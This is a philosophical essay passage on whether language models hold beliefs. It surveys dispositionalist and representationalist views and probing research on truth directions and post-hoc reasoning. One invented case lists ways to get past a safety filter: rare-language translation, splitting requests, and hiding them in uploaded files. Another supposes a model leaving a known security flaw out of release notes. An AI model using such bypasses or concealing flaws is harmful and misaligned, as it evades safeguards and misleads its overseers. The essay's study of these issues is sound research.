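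Roughly, a language model believes* a claim if it affirms the claim when asked, brings it up when it is relevant to something else, rarely denies it or professes ignorance of it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing all this unless it is given new evidence. Schwitzgebel wrote in March 2025 that the models of the time did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, listed the elements in order, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these slips are weak evidence about current ones. Even then, he thought that models did well enough on widely known facts, such as the capital of France, to count as believing* them.

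Belief* is probably the notion we need for evaluative judgments. Someone deciding whether to rely on a security review wants to know if the reviewer will stand by it and act on it, but doesn't need to know whether the reviewer feels anything.

### What a probe could find

Daniel Dennett had earlier defended a view that Schwitzgebel also counts as superficialist. Dennett pointed out that we often predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. He called this taking the intentional stance. On his view, if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour this way, the system has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it, and we don't need to find each of them stored inside it.

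In a 1970s review of Fodor's work, Dennett gave a now well-known example. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase that queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early". The attitude was tacit, a by-product of rules about other things.

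This could happen, for example, in a chess program that rates positions higher when its pieces can reach more squares. From the middle of an empty board, a queen can reach 27 squares and a knight only 8, so the program would tend to bring its queen out early. An engineer who searched its code for a rule about early queen moves would find only the rule about counting squares.

For a dispositionalist, a model may believe "this safeguard is adequate" even if a probe finds no trace of that claim. The probe may have looked in the wrong layer or been too simple, but even a perfect search that found nothing would not settle the question. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan how to get more molybdenum and feel pleased when they succeed. They clearly value molybdenum over gold, and we can know that without knowing anything about what is inside their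 heads.

The failed search would still be useful, because if the model's verdict, repairs and release decisions come from separate rules, we have less reason to expect them to agree in a situation nobody has tested.

A positive probe result doesn't settle whether a model has a belief either. Schwitzgebel also imagines a woman named Andi. A future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in her brain, but she says that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she is surprised if a zookeeper corrects her. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to say that she believes the stored sentence. By the same reasoning, a probe that read "adequate" in a model that never relied on the safeguard would have found information about the safeguard, but not a belief about it.

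This case is a weaker objection to representationalism than it may seem, because a sentence that plays no part in Andi's reasoning or actions would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition. In practice, both sides would ask a researcher who finds a promising direction to check what else changes with it.

Dispositionalists can also test a language model more thoroughly than a person. Most of Ben's dispositions concern situations that will never arise, and asking him about the bridge reminds him that it is closed. A researcher can give a model the same description of a safeguard in a thousand separate conversations, none of which affects the others.

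### A safeguard in three contexts

In an invented case, a company is about to launch a homework chatbot with a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the chatbot. The company requires the filter to be good enough to launch with on its own. A language model receives this standard and the same description of the filter in three separate conversations. In the first, an engineer asks for a review, and the model writes that the filter is adequate. In the second, an engineer asks the model to attack the filter, and the model lists three ways to get past it: translating a request into a rare language, splitting it into innocent-looking parts, and hiding it in an uploaded file. In the third, the model plans the launch and, without being asked about the filter, adds a second layer that checks the chatbot's answers.

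The review fits the hypothesis that the model believes* the safeguard is adequate. The list of attacks seems to count against it, but the model had been told to find attacks, and it could do so even if it believed* the safeguard was adequate. The second layer could also be excused, because the model may add extra checks to every plan out of habit.

The engineers can test that excuse by running each task 20 times and repeating the planning task with a much stronger filter. Suppose the model calls the original filter adequate in 19 of 20 reviews but relies on it alone in only 2 of 20 plans. With the stronger filter, it relies on that filter alone in 17 of 20 plans, so it doesn't add a second layer to everything. Suppose the model also gives split requests as its reason for adding the second layer. It is then treating one of its own attacks as a serious problem when it plans, but as no obstacle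 to adequacy when it reviews. Since the standard is the same in both tasks, the difference can't come from two meanings of "adequate".

Low confidence doesn't explain this pattern. The model treats the filter as adequate in 95% of reviews and 10% of plans. Those figures average 52.5%, but a model that was about half sure would hedge in both tasks, and this one gives firm, opposite answers.

The review is the only task in which the model is asked whether the filter is adequate. That is a reason to doubt that its plans reveal what it really believes, even if actions are usually better evidence of belief than words. The model might instead believe that the filter is adequate while reviewing and inadequate while planning. Schwitzgebel describes a difficulty for this kind of view in the case of Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but is suspicious when he comes home late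 with bloodshot eyes. If her belief changes with the situation, it is unclear what she believes while she is working on a client's accounts and not thinking about her son. The same question arises about what the model believes about the filter while it is translating a recipe.

Schwitzgebel says that once all of Geraldine's dispositions are clear, there are no further facts about what she believes. The best answer for the model, too, would be to say that it approves the filter in reviews and doesn't rely on it in plans. "The model thinks the filter is adequate" is acceptable shorthand for an engineer who wants to predict the next review, but not for one who is deciding whether to let the model approve launches.

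A probe trained on the reviews might output "adequate" in reviews and "inadequate" in plans, and be right about the model both times. It might instead output "adequate" in every conversation, even those where the model adds the second layer. A representationalist could then say the model has the belief but doesn't use it when planning, while a dispositionalist would say that not using it is part of what makes this an in-between case.

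### Do dispositions explain anything?

In 2018, the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argued that dispositions can't cause behavior in the way we expect beliefs to. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass; something has to hit it. Similarly, someone disposed to go to the fridge won't get off the couch until something happens in their mind, such as the activation of a stored representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reasoned that if representations cause the behavior, they are better candidates for beliefs than dispositions are.

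One of their examples is an old experiment with playing cards. People told to pick out the spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although the cards are the same. A representationalist can explain this, because the second instruction contains negations, which take extra work to apply to each card. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different dispositions to sort quickly, but that only restates the result.

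Schwitzgebel has answered the general complaint in a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), where he allows that stored representations might give people their dispositions. He can therefore accept the representationalist's explanation of the card experiment and deny only that the representation is the belief. He also argues, in *Superficialism About Belief*, that "because" doesn't have to introduce a hidden inner cause, since we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. This is a fair point about how people talk, but it doesn't supply the mechanism his critics want. He adds that describing the human mechanism gives us a science of human belief, which would be a poor guide to whether an alien or a machine believes anything.

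He also doubts that the mechanism is as tidy as representationalists suppose. The example in his 2016 post is his belief that his daughter is at school. He also believes that she is at JFK Elementary, that Kate is there now, and that Kate is in Ms. Salinas' class. Either his mind stores all of these beliefs separately or it stores some and derives the rest, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) raises the same difficulty about causes, asking which of a person's many possible, nearly equivalent representations produced a given action.

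Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could answer such questions. Someone who has stored "there are eight planets" should confirm it faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets", which takes an extra inference. The test doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a model passes every token through the same number of layers. Researchers could instead check the layer at which each statement's truth becomes readable. Probes of judgments face a practical difficulty, because a direction that separates adequate safeguards from inadequate ones may fit "this is adequate", "this meets the standard" and "a reviewer would pass this" equally well.

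In a later post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel poses a dilemma for representationalists. They can say that a system stores a representation whenever it has the right dispositions, but then they are dispositionalists under another name. Or they can commit to a specific claim about how the mind is built, which might be wrong.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right that dispositions need a mechanism, and Schwitzgebel doesn't deny that there is one. In the discussion under the 2022 post, he concedes that whether to call the mechanism or the pattern "belief" is partly a choice of words, though he thinks practical considerations favour the pattern. It is still an empirical question whether minds contain separate states whose contents match the sentences we use to report beliefs. In 2016, he wrote of the day when scientists find such a structure: "That day, I abandon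 dispositionalism." By 2022, he expected a perfect representationalist theory to weaken his case but perhaps not defeat it. Superficialism seems to require the later position, since a discovery about the mechanism would not change what people care about on the surface.

### Different mechanisms behind the same pattern

Stored representations can also explain in-between cases. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish failing to store something from failing to retrieve it. They also think people keep their beliefs in separate collections, which may contradict each other and be active at different times.

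Moore and Botterill build on this by sorting Schwitzgebel's examples according to cause. You still have a representation of Konstantin's name but have trouble retrieving it. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates, has two conflicting beliefs. Ben consciously believes that the bridge is closed, while an older belief or plain habit controls his driving. If we say only that each partly matches a stereotype, we miss these differences.

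The invented model's inconsistency could also come from any of several mechanisms. The model might assess the filter as adequate in every conversation but fail to use that assessment when it plans. It might form both a favourable and an unfavourable assessment each time, with the task determining which one guides the answer. Or it might assess nothing, and have learned separately that reviews tend to end in approval and that launch plans tend to contain several layers. An engineer who wants to fix the inconsistency needs to know which mechanism is responsible.

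Schwitzgebel conceded part of this point before his critics made it. In 2001 and 2002, he presented in-between cases as a difficulty for representationalists. But in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* he wrote that representationalists should expect such cases too, because a stored representation may play only part of the role of a belief. He thought belief seems like a strict yes or no because of metaphors such as sentences in a "belief box". Moore and Botterill accept that there may be no definite answer about what a person really believes. So both sides can agree that it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that you believe your friend was called Konstantin.

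Schwitzgebel still disagrees with Moore and Botterill about whether anything important is left to discover once the dispositions are known. He doesn't object to looking for mechanisms, since he invites research in his 2002 paper into why a person fits some parts of a stereotype and not others. He could add that different mechanisms usually produce different dispositions. For example, a hint would help someone recall Konstantin's name, but it wouldn't settle Antonio's mind about God. That is true, but a theory of the mechanism helps in deciding which hints to try. Moore and Botterill therefore seem to have the stronger argument on this point, at least for anyone who wants to change what a system does as well as describe it.

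### Does each belief have a stereotype?

Moore and Botterill's other objection, which they consider decisive, is that most beliefs have no typical effects, because what people do with a belief depends on everything else they believe and want. Socrates knew the cup contained hemlock, and he drank it. Someone who believes it is half past six in the morning may get up or go back to sleep. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly disposes anyone to do anything except say so in a quiz. The belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have a stereotype only because so many people like beer, and a person who couldn't bear to have alcohol in the house would throw it out. Moore and Botterill compare Schwitzgebel's account to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by each means of transport.

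The closest thing to a reply came from Schwitzgebel, two decades before the objection. Roderick Chisholm had argued in 1957 that a man who believes his aunt is about to arrive at the station is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her. Schwitzgebel agreed, but said that this was no problem for him. Chisholm was arguing against the project of replacing all talk of the mind with talk of behaviour. Schwitzgebel isn't trying to do that, so he can mention desires and other beliefs when he describes a disposition.

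This answers the charge of circularity but not the complaint that the list of dispositions would be endless and disorderly. Schwitzgebel doesn't think anyone needs to write the list out, because people can extend it as they go. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to put off an unwanted suitor, and we see at once that this fits her belief. But we seem to see it by combining what she believes with what she wants, which suggests that we understand the content of the belief first and work out the dispositions from it. Moore and Botterill say roughly this, and the 2002 reply doesn't address it.

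In response, a dispositionalist could stop matching dispositions to beliefs one at a time. Owens (2014) defends a version of dispositionalism on which having certain beliefs, desires and character traits is just having certain dispositions. The whole set of attitudes could then correspond to the whole set of dispositions, without a separate stereotype for each belief.

The objection matters in practice for anyone testing a model. A programmer who believes that a function has no security flaw will release it, while an attacker with the same belief will look for a way in somewhere else. If a model approves a flawed function, it may have judged the function secure, or it may have noticed the flaw and approved the function anyway for some other reason. The tester cannot tell which from the approval unless they also know what the model is trying to achieve.

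## The view that a judgment is formed when the question is asked

The two views described so far both allow a judgment to exist before anyone asks for it, as an inner state or as a pattern of tendencies. On a third view, a model forms a judgment only when a question or task calls for one. A model that approves a flawed function, for example, may not have judged it until someone asked for a verdict. Reading the function gave the model only what it needed to form one, so a researcher who probed for the judgment earlier would have had nothing to find.

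### Believing and being ready to believe

The philosopher William Lycan wrote in 1986 that his wife Mary believed she was less than eighteen feet tall. She had presumably never thought about it, but she would have agreed at once if asked. Robert Audi argued in 1994 that people in Mary's position don't yet have the belief, only a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form the belief once the question comes up. He distinguished this from a dispositional belief, which someone already holds while not thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates dispositional belief with the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous even though the thought rarely crosses his mind.

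Audi granted that the first explanation to come to mind for Mary's quick answer is that she already believed the claim. He didn't think it was the best explanation, because people can form some beliefs quickly and with hardly any effort. Paterson (2018) adds in *Doxastic Dispositions* that on Lycan's view Mary would have infinitely many beliefs, since she would also believe that she is less than nineteen feet tall, less than twenty, and so on.

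A dispositionalist might object that Mary's readiness to say yes already is the belief. Paterson, who also thinks beliefs are dispositions, replies with the example of glasses that darken in sunlight. Indoors, the lenses don't yet filter light as dark lenses do, but they are disposed to start doing so in sunlight. Similarly, Paterson argues, Mary doesn't yet have the dispositions that make up the belief, but she is disposed to acquire them. This reply is most convincing when forming the belief takes some work, but in Mary's case the change, if there is one, takes no longer than understanding the question.

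In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Schwitzgebel gives an example that takes some work. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but most people don't believe it until they have done the sum. The example is a problem for representationalists who say we believe whatever we can swiftly derive from what we have stored, because their view implies that people who know the rule believe this about 112 before doing the sum. Schwitzgebel admits that the border between believing and being disposed to believe is fuzzy.

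In *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) define dispositional belief more broadly, as information available to the mind. By this definition, most adults believe many truths of arithmetic that they have never considered. Their main example is Kate, who has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death but panics in an exam and writes "1603" feeling that she is guessing. Kate plausibly believed this throughout, because she had stored the answer and panic only blocked her access to it. But most people have never stored an answer about 112. "Available" covers both answers that someone has to retrieve and answers that they have to work out.

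The difference matters when a language model has read a function but has not been asked whether it is secure. Suppose the function pastes a user's input into a database query, and the model's task is to write release notes. The model may already have concluded that the function is unsafe, or it may have registered only where the input comes from and where it goes. In either case, it might write release notes that don't mention the flaw, then report the flaw when someone asks about security. If it had already concluded that the function was unsafe, it left out something important and perhaps concealed it. If it hadn't, it had the relevant facts but had not yet worked out what they implied. On Rose and Schaffer's definition, it could count in both cases as believing that the function was unsafe.

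### Stored and constructed attitudes

Psychologists have a similar dispute about people's likes and dislikes, which they call attitudes. Their evidence comes from people, so it is only an analogy for language models. In *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, Fazio (2007) holds that an attitude is an association in memory between an object and an overall evaluation of it. Just as people associate "doctor" with "nurse", they may associate cockroaches with "yuck". Fazio calls this evaluative knowledge and thinks memory represents it like any other knowledge. If language models worked this way, researchers could probe at least some of their judgments as they probe stored facts.

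If attitudes are associations in memory, repetition should strengthen them. In 1982, Fazio and colleagues had some people copy their ratings onto several forms, and they later answered questions about their attitudes more quickly than the others. This fits a stronger link in memory, but practice might also make people faster at working out an answer.

Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, argues that people form evaluations when they need them, using whatever information is in mind at the time. Timothy Wilson and Sara Hodges defended a similar view in 1992 and called the rival account the "file-drawer" model. Some of Schwarz's evidence comes from tests of automatic reactions, which psychologists had hoped would reveal people's stored attitudes without interference from deliberate thought. In one such test, people reacted more negatively to pictures of the same Black faces when the background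 was an urban street than when it was a church. People also react automatically to objects they have never seen before, for which they can't have stored an evaluation.

Fazio also thinks people have no stored evaluation of many things, including new objects. So both sides can agree that a person judging a new object, the closest case to a model reviewing a new function, has to construct the evaluation, though perhaps partly from stored reactions to familiar parts, such as a dangerous library call in new code. Schwarz doesn't think any single experiment could settle the wider dispute, and would favor whichever account is simpler and more useful for research.

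A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so unlike a person, it can't build up a stored judgment by judging the same function in one conversation after another. Within a conversation, however, a written verdict stays in the text, and the model can draw on it for every later word. Asking for a verdict can therefore turn a judgment formed on the spot into a stored one. Schwarz mentions a similar effect in people, where answering a single question affected whether they later bought expensive goods. A researcher who asks for a verdict and then checks whether the model acts on it therefore isn't testing what the model would have done unasked.

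### What a model can work out before the question

In most language models, each position in the text receives information only from earlier positions. If a prompt presents a function and then asks whether it is secure, the question cannot affect the hidden states over the function, so anything a probe detects there must come from the function and the text before it. If the question comes first, it can affect how the model processes the function. To find out whether a model judges a function's security without being asked, a researcher therefore has to put the question after the function or leave it out.

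Training encourages a model to work out whatever helps it predict later text. When a model reads a function in code, this probably includes what the function does and where its inputs come from. It may also include whether the code looks unsafe, because unsafe code is more likely to come before a warning or a bug report. But the model is unlikely to work out in advance the answer to every question someone could ask about the function, such as whether it is fast, readable, or suitable for a bank.

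A probe can score perfectly at this stage even if the model hasn't drawn a conclusion. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 if user input reaches the database query and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 if the code cleans the input and 0 otherwise. The function is unsafe only when the first number is 1 and the second is 0. A linear probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives unsafe functions a score of 1 and all others 0 or −1, so its AUROC is 1.0. But the subtraction happens in the probe, and the model may never have combined the two facts. In Audi's terms, the model might have only a disposition to believe that the function is unsafe.

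Detecting certain flaws with a linear probe would rule out this explanation. Suppose two parts of a program exchange data, and the program is unsafe if exactly one of them uses a new format. If 1 marks a part that uses the new format and 0 marks one that doesn't, the safe combinations are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the unsafe ones are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear probe with weights *a* and *b* gives the safe combinations scores of 0 and *a* + *b*, and the unsafe ones *a* and *b*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b*, so no cutoff can have both unsafe scores above it and both safe scores below it. If a linear probe could still detect the flaw before the question was asked, the model's own layers must have combined the two facts. They might have done so by accident, which researchers could check by repeating the test on a model with random weights, as Bao and colleagues did for facts.

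The question specifies which property to assess and sometimes which standard to use, and probes tend to be more accurate after it. When the question is whether a safeguard is adequate, it may be the first part of the prompt that states the safeguard's purpose, in which case the model would have no threshold to apply before then.

Other judgments also need written reasoning. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it produces its next word. Following an input through thirty function calls might take more steps than that. If the model writes "the input is still unchecked after the tenth call", it can continue from that result.

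*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) looked for the products of such reasoning in hidden states. The researchers copied hidden states from a run in which the model reasoned in writing into a run in which it answered directly. On average, 17% of the copied states recovered the answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of the states therefore carried enough of the reasoning to make the written steps unnecessary, but most did not.

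### Predicting a verdict before the reasoning

A model's answer may be fixed before it starts writing out its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were to judge whether historical statements contained anachronisms, whether conclusions followed from premises, whether social behaviour was acceptable, and whether sentences about sport, such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up", were plausible.

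Each prompt included four solved examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the final colon, before the model had written anything. For each task, they built a difference-of-averages probe from 500 examples and tested it on 500 more. The labels were the model's eventual "yes" or "no" answers, whether or not they were correct. Cox and colleagues also randomised which answer was A and which was B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

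The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models and the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned in writing instead of answering directly.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

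Detecting the correct answer can't explain the probe's near-perfect results. With written reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have scored about 0.67 if the model's errors were evenly split between "yes" and "no".

Cox and colleagues suggest that logical deduction was less predictable because the models worked out the answer while writing. That is plausible, but the usefulness of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning helped almost as much with sport, where the answers were much easier to predict. Of the five models, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logical deduction, rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet its answers on that task were the most predictable. Perhaps judging a sports sentence mostly requires recalling a fact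 or two, which a model can do before it writes, while a deduction depends on intermediate results that the model doesn't have yet.

A model's answer can be predictable and still be open to change. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. When they instead replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, although the probes had predicted answers on that task almost perfectly. The models seem to have leaned strongly towards an answer before they reasoned, but text in their context could easily override that leaning.

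Steering suggests that the leaning influences the answer. Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden state while the models wrote, and this changed more answers than adding a random direction of the same length. Some of the models' reasoning then included invented facts, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. In other cases the facts were right but the conclusion didn't follow from them. The researchers kept steering while the models gave their answers, so part of the effect may have been on the choice of the final word rather than on the reasoning. In a further test on one model trained to reason before answering, the probe predicted answers with some success, but steering rarely changed them.

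These results are good evidence that a verdict can precede the reasoning that supposedly leads to it, but not that it can precede the question, because the request for a verdict came before the colon in every prompt. A judgment formed in response to the question would produce the same results as one formed earlier.

### Is a reliable judgment as good as a stored one?

If a model reaches the same verdict on a function every time it is asked, it may not seem to matter that it had no verdict beforehand. People trust a calculator even though it works out 48 × 76 when asked instead of storing the answer. Even recalling a stored fact takes some computation, as Geva and colleagues showed when they traced the steps from "Beats Music" to "Apple". A dispositionalist could add that believing a verdict partly consists in reliably reaching it.

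In Schwarz's account, a judgment can be stable without being stored, because people reach similar judgments at different times when they draw on similar information. New information changes a judgment only if it supports a different one. Schwarz also cites a review which found that the context of a survey question affected people's reports of strong attitudes no less than their reports of weak ones, even though strong attitudes resisted open persuasion.

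Suppose a language model gives the verdict "secure" in 99 of 100 runs of the same review prompt. Because these runs share almost all their inputs, they are strong evidence of how the model will answer that prompt, but much weaker evidence of how it will answer one that mentions a recent break-in. They are even weaker evidence of whether the model would consider security when writing release notes. People's stated judgments also predict their behaviour best when the judgment and the behaviour draw on similar information. Schwarz reports that the correlation between attitudes and behaviour reaches only about 0.40 even after researchers allow for the conditions that affect it.

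For routine reviews, then, the objection is right, because someone always asks the question and the inputs stay much the same. It is wrong for tasks that the judgment ought to affect but in which nobody raises the subject. A stored judgment can also go unused in such tasks, as when Ben knew that the bridge was closed and drove towards it anyway. But if the model never forms the judgment, there is nothing to retrieve, and the remedy is to make the model generate the question itself.

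### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different predictions for five kinds of test, shown in the table. These predictions are tendencies rather than strict consequences, because a defender of any view could blame an unexpected result on a poor probe.

| Test | Inner state | Pattern of dispositions | Formed when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of facts | Readings of well-known facts stay the same in new contexts | Behaviour is consistent for well-known facts and patchy for others | Facts are more stable than judgments, because the model only has to recall them |
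| Changed answer formats | The reading stays the same even if the answer changes | Formats may disagree, which would suggest an in-between belief | The reading is stable only if each format leads the model to make the same assessment |
| Single items against pairs | A probe can read each item alone, and comparisons follow from those readings | The model may be consistent in one task and not in the other | Comparisons may work better, because the second item supplies a standard |
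| Changed persona or conversation | The reading stays the same while the model plays a part | Playing a part excuses some answers, but a lasting change across tasks is a change of belief | The reading can change with the verdict, because the persona and conversation are inputs to it |
| Agreement with an independent answer key | High where the model is competent | No fixed level, because a consistent pattern can be consistently wrong | High only where the model can work out the answer by the time of the reading |

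## Are stored facts themselves stable when probed?

Several of these predictions use well-known facts as a baseline. If a probe's reading of "this safeguard is adequate" changes when someone rewords the prompt, that tells us something specific to judgments only if the reading of "Paris is in France" is steadier under the same change. Researchers have tested how steady the readings of facts are by negating the statements, putting other sentences in front of them, changing which statements count as true, and asking for the same fact in different ways.

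### Negated facts

A model that represents "the earth orbits the sun" as true should represent "the earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false. Early truth probes often failed this test. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences classified 37–41% of negated scientific statements correctly. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%, which means the probes tended to get negations backwards. Further training on the affirmative versions of the same statements, and on 550 negated statements about companies, raised accuracy to only 53–60%.

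Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method from Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a probe that gives the two sentences probabilities adding up to 1, with one close to 1 and the other close to 0. But a probe can meet both conditions by detecting the word "not". At the model's last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. About half of each were true, and the probe's accuracy was 55%.

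Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection would apply even to a probe that handled negation. On the simple sentences that researchers can label with confidence, truth coincides with common belief. Checking for consistency doesn't separate the two, because the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it is false or not commonly believed. Even accurate readings may not reflect the model's own beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but they are not his opinions.

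The experimental failure now looks specific to certain models and probing methods. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues concluded that the failures came from weaker models representing truth inconsistently, not from the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass while making many mistakes.

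The layer also matters, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, so they ranked nearly all false statements above the true ones. From the middle layers onwards, probes trained the same way also did well on negated statements.

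A probe could produce this reversal by measuring how strongly the model associates the city with the country. "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is not in France" (false) would both score high, while "Paris is not in Australia" (true) would score low. The model would combine the association with the "not" only in later layers.

Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12, about halfway through this change, two directions accounted for similar shares of the truth-related variation, one that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. Bao and colleagues had probed the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, which may explain some of their mixed results. Depth is less likely to explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann reported, because they probed three of the last nine layers. Their older model or their small neural-network probes may have caused it.

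### Facts that take several steps

Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements that required no new kind of knowledge. For example, checking that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany requires only counting and knowledge of where cities are. The truth of such statements became readable in much later layers than the truth of single facts, at about the same depth as the truth of sums. The truth directions for counting and arithmetic also varied more from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues concluded that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model can recall the answer, and fail when it has to compute and keep intermediate results.

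Statements about two cities were an exception. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is worded as a count, but a model can check it by confirming that each city is in France. Its truth became readable about as early as that of ordinary facts. How early a statement's truth becomes readable seems to depend on the work the statement requires rather than whether it sounds like a fact or a calculation. Most evaluative judgments are closer to the five-city statement, because the model has to combine several observations about what it is judging.

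Training a probe on simple facts can still be useful. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. The model answered 55% of the questions correctly, and 64% of the answers the probe classified as true were correct. Those figures imply that the probe classified about 93% of the correct answers as true, but also about 65% of the wrong ones. A probe that is almost perfect on sentences about cities can therefore be a weak filter for the model's own answers.

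### Relevant and irrelevant context

A probe's reading can change with the context and still be reliable, so a fair test of stability has to separate changes caused by relevant information from changes caused by irrelevant text. For example, a reviewer who learns that a filter misses requests split into several parts should become less confident that the filter is adequate, but a paragraph about the company's car park should make no difference.

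In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) probed the hidden states over proposed answers to school science questions, such as which month has the shortest days in New York. Before each answer, they placed premises that supported or contradicted it, such as a statement that December falls in New York's winter. In other versions, they called the premises incorrect, replaced them with other sentences, or scrambled them into random characters.

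The probes responded to relevant premises. With Llama-2-7b, one probe trained on answers without premises gave an average probability of 0.75 to answers the premises supported and 0.25 to answers they contradicted. When the text called the same premises incorrect, the averages moved closer together, to 0.61 and 0.39. Schouten and colleagues consider it coherent for a model either to accept such a denial for the sake of the text or to rely on stored knowledge, such as that December is a winter month. In later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo leaned more towards accepting what the text asserted than the version without instruction tuning did.

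Irrelevant text also had a large effect. Schouten and colleagues divided the change it caused by the change a real premise caused, so 0 means no effect and 1 means an effect as large as the premise's. For the same probe, random characters scored 0.89 and the replacement sentences 0.85. So if a real premise raised an answer's reading from 0.50 to 0.70, a typical replacement would move it up or down by about 0.17. Some of the replacements may have been slightly relevant, since they were candidate premises that human annotators had rejected, but the random characters were not relevant at all. Probes trained with premises in place were less affected, with scores mostly between 0.4 and 0.7.

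These results can be reconciled with another finding by Bao and colleagues, whose probes did about as well with wrongly answered example questions in the prompt as with correctly answered ones. A probe's AUROC depends only on how it ranks the answers. If irrelevant text lowers every score by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, even though some true answers may now fall below the cutoff.

Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where the probe was accurate but ignored the premises, and found none. Such a layer might have contained the model's estimate of whether the claim is true, independent of context, which is what someone looking for a stored fact would hope to find.

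To test whether the truth directions play a role in this process, Schouten and colleagues edited Llama-2-13b's hidden states over the premises. Moving a premise towards "false" lowered the readings of answers it supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised those of answers it contradicted. The directions therefore seem to help carry information from one sentence to the next. But they measured the effect along the same direction they had edited, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have answered differently.

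### Changing what counts as true

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested probes by changing the labels instead of the prompt. The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including statements about invented places ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") and fictional ones ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"). They then relabelled one of these groups as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of the originally true statements it no longer classified as true.

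The first version of the study reported that up to 40% of classifications changed when the researchers relabelled invented statements as true, and at most 8.2% when they relabelled fictional ones. Word definitions gave the worst results. A revised version, with 21 models instead of 16, replaces these figures with much lower ones. Whether the researchers relabelled the invented or the fictional statements, the new probes rejected fewer than 2% of true statements about cities, 4% about medicines and 8% about definitions.

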